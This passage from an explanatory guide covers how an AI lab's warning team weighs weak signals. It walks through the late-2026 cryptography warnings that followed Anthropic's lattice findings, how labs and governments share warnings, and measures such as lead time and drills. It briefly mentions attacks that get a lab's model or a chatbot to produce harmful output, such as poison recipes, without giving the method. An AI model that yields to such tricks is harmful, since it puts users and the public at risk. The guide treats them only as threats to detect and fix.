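The log of dropped items should give the reason for dropping each one and what would reverse the decision. Miles and colleagues note that a single anomaly is rarely enough to raise an alarm because most data are noisy, and that a striking anomaly may make people doubt the data instead. The lab needs a record of faint signs to notice when several of them together justify concern.

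Suppose a danger has a 0.5% chance of being real, and each report is ten times as likely to appear if the danger is real than if it isn't. One report raises the chance to about 5%, a second to 33% and a third to 83%. This calculation holds only if the reports are independent. A simple rule would be to reopen any topic on which three reports from separate sources were dropped within six months.

Some outside events should reopen an assessment without debate about whether they matter. A lab could add to the triggers in the EU Code a rival's withdrawal of a model, a formal warning from a security agency, or a model passing a test score years before the lab's forecasters expected. When one of these events occurs, the owner books the review for the next working day.

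### The cryptography warnings of late 2026

In the last weeks of 2026, many security teams had to sort two cryptography warnings that arrived within three days of each other and looked like a single warning. Only one concerned systems that were already weaker than people had thought.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic privately shares results on lattice cryptography with several outside experts |
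| 26 November | *Nature* publishes an article speculating about a major cryptographic breakthrough |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers, and a panel of cryptographers publishes its assessment |
| 2 December | US agencies warn that AI companies have found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use |
| 3 December | Britain's cybersecurity agency says this is a separate discovery; the US standards agency, NIST, responds to Anthropic's papers |
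| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that each found weaknesses and reported them to the US government |

Lattice cryptography is the mathematics behind new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, and results supporting the security of other lattice systems. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours before publication, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the older methods that protect the internet. According to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026), the review panel added to the speculation by launching a website that listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement.

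The panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had two weeks with the results before they became public. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is a good example of triage because it separates a mathematical advance from a practical danger. The attack runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which for the simplest case means a number of steps that grows roughly like

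n^(log n)

where n measures the size of each structured part of the problem. This grows far more slowly than the exponential functions that cryptographers rely on. But the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more parts, so the improvement helps an attacker much less than the formula suggests. Even against the weakest versions of the two standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks that are already impractical. The panel called it "galactic" in scale, while expecting others to improve it.

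CIRG advised continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. A hurried reader who saw "attack on the new standards" might have stopped the move instead. CIRG also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that engineers can replace one scheme quickly. These steps make sense whether or not the attack improves, so organizations could take them without waiting to find out.

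The second warning came two days later, in a joint statement from the NSA (the US code-breaking and security agency) and two other US offices. It reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards and to remove several older methods. Its guidance did not say that anyone had broken those methods. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's push, and a mathematical cryptographer called such an NSA warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). A warning deserves more weight when it comes from an organisation that seldom issues them.

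At first, outsiders could not tell whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. On 3 December, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned other algorithms, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

That evening, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the expression of confidence appears to cover only the published lattice work, though a reader could easily take it as reassurance about both warnings. NIST named no algorithms and did not link to the statement from its home page or news pages.

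Finding that a rumour has a bad origin removes one piece of evidence for it but doesn't show that it is false. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) traces much of the early talk to a misreading of a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that labs were holding back major discoveries. A careful analyst who followed the rumour to this source might have dismissed it, yet OpenAI and Anthropic did have unpublished findings.

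Knodel thinks commentators should have waited for the experts, and praises the panel. Soghoian instead blames official vagueness for the panic and wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. Knodel's advice worked well for the lattice papers, which had a public expert assessment from the first day. It helped much less with the second warning, because the experts who knew the details could not discuss them. Outsiders had to rely on clues, such as which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove in its guidance.

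A bank or hospital could still have made a sensible decision on 2 December without knowing which algorithm was weak. It could have listed where it used older encryption, protected its most sensitive data first and asked suppliers for dates. Rushing all the changes through in a week would have been a mistake, because a botched change to encryption can shut down the systems it is supposed to protect.

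### Passing warnings on

The lattice results reached outside experts because Anthropic chose to share them. Labs can also share information with one another under a standing agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

A useful warning between labs is quite short. The lab with the spreadsheet problem could send a harmless test file, the number of successes in a hundred attempts, the date on which the university will publish, and a contact for questions. The lab would leave out users' data and anything about its own plans. The recipients would run the test and share their results, so that everyone learned how common the flaw was. Computer security teams often add a Traffic Light Protocol label to show how widely a warning may be shared, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

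Labs share successful attacks more readily than failures. CIRG asked labs to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Twenty failed attempts by a strong model are useful evidence that a system is sound. Another lab may repeat the work if there is no record of them.

Competition law makes lawyers cautious about sharing warnings with rivals, because American and European law both prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Telling a rival about a flaw carries little risk, but discussing prices or release dates is much riskier, as is jointly promising to delay a product, even for safety. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to cause problems, and in 2015 Congress passed a temporary exemption for it. But a method for getting a chatbot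 to give poison recipes may not count as a cybersecurity threat. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A neutral body can reduce the risk by collecting the reports and passing on only the technical facts.

Labs can warn governments with less worry about competition law. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have worked with labs under voluntary agreements, and the cryptography findings went to the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. Both companies had planned to replace their own vulnerable encryption several years from now, but they now plan to do it in the first half of 2027. This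 change is stronger evidence of how seriously they take the problem than their public wording is.

Secrecy gives defenders time before attackers learn the method, but it also limits who can defend themselves. Britain's agency heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, while a regulator without such a partner had only the public statement. Because the companies won't say when they made the discoveries, nobody outside can work out how long the warning took to reach the public.

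The US government may tighten its control of such findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering security clearances for people who do such work, a first look for itself at important findings, and limits on commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses. It is unclear whether these would be binding.

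A first look would give the government time to protect its own systems. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. Limits on commercial users would also stop some outsiders who might find and report a flaw. Someone elsewhere could make the same discovery while the people relying on the weak system don't know about it.

### Measuring the team

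The first measure is lead time, which the team can calculate only if it records when each step happened. In the spreadsheet case, the record might read:

| Step | Day |
|---|---|
| The university group posts its paper | 0 |
| The lab's search finds it | 3 |
| A colleague gets the trick to work on the lab's model | 4 |
| Someone with authority orders the repair | 6 |
| The crude filter goes live | 9 |
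| The repair is finished | 62 |
| Criminals start using the trick | 84 |

The team noticed the signal 81 days before the danger arrived, and the lab finished with 22 days to spare. If the decision had taken three weeks instead of two days, the margin would have been three days. By recording dates for a few dozen items, the lab can see whether searching, testing or waiting for managers takes the most time. It should count missed dangers as having zero lead time, since averaging only the successes would overstate the team's performance.

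Misses are harder to count because the team finds only some of them. With the percentages at the start of this section, the lab would catch about 86 real warnings a year and miss about 34. If later reviews uncovered 12 of the 34, the team would calculate that it had caught 88% of real warnings, when the true figure was 72%. A team that reviews its misses thoroughly will look worse than a less thorough one, so managers should compare teams by their results on planted items instead.

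The lab should count false alarms separately for investigations and for warnings to senior staff. If an investigation takes 1% of the resources that early action would save, dozens of fruitless investigations for each real danger are worthwhile. A chief executive will tolerate fewer false warnings than that. Still, if every warning a team escalates proves right, the team is probably holding back too many uncertain ones.

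The team should also count a warning as false only if the flaw wasn't real when the team raised the alarm. Otherwise, a correct warning may look like a false alarm because the lab fixed its model and nobody was harmed.

The number of decisions that warnings change is the closest measure of whether the work is useful. Decision-makers can write down their plan in one line before reading a warning, then note afterwards whether it changed. Stopping an unnecessary repair counts as much as starting a necessary one. The numbers will be small and partly subjective, and a team that wants to look influential could exaggerate its warnings, so managers should read this measure alongside the false alarms.

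Once or twice a year, the lab can test the whole process by having a trusted outsider send in a realistic report of a flaw that engineers have planted in a test copy of the model. Only the organisers know it is a drill. They record how long the lab takes to order a repair and where the report waited in the meantime.
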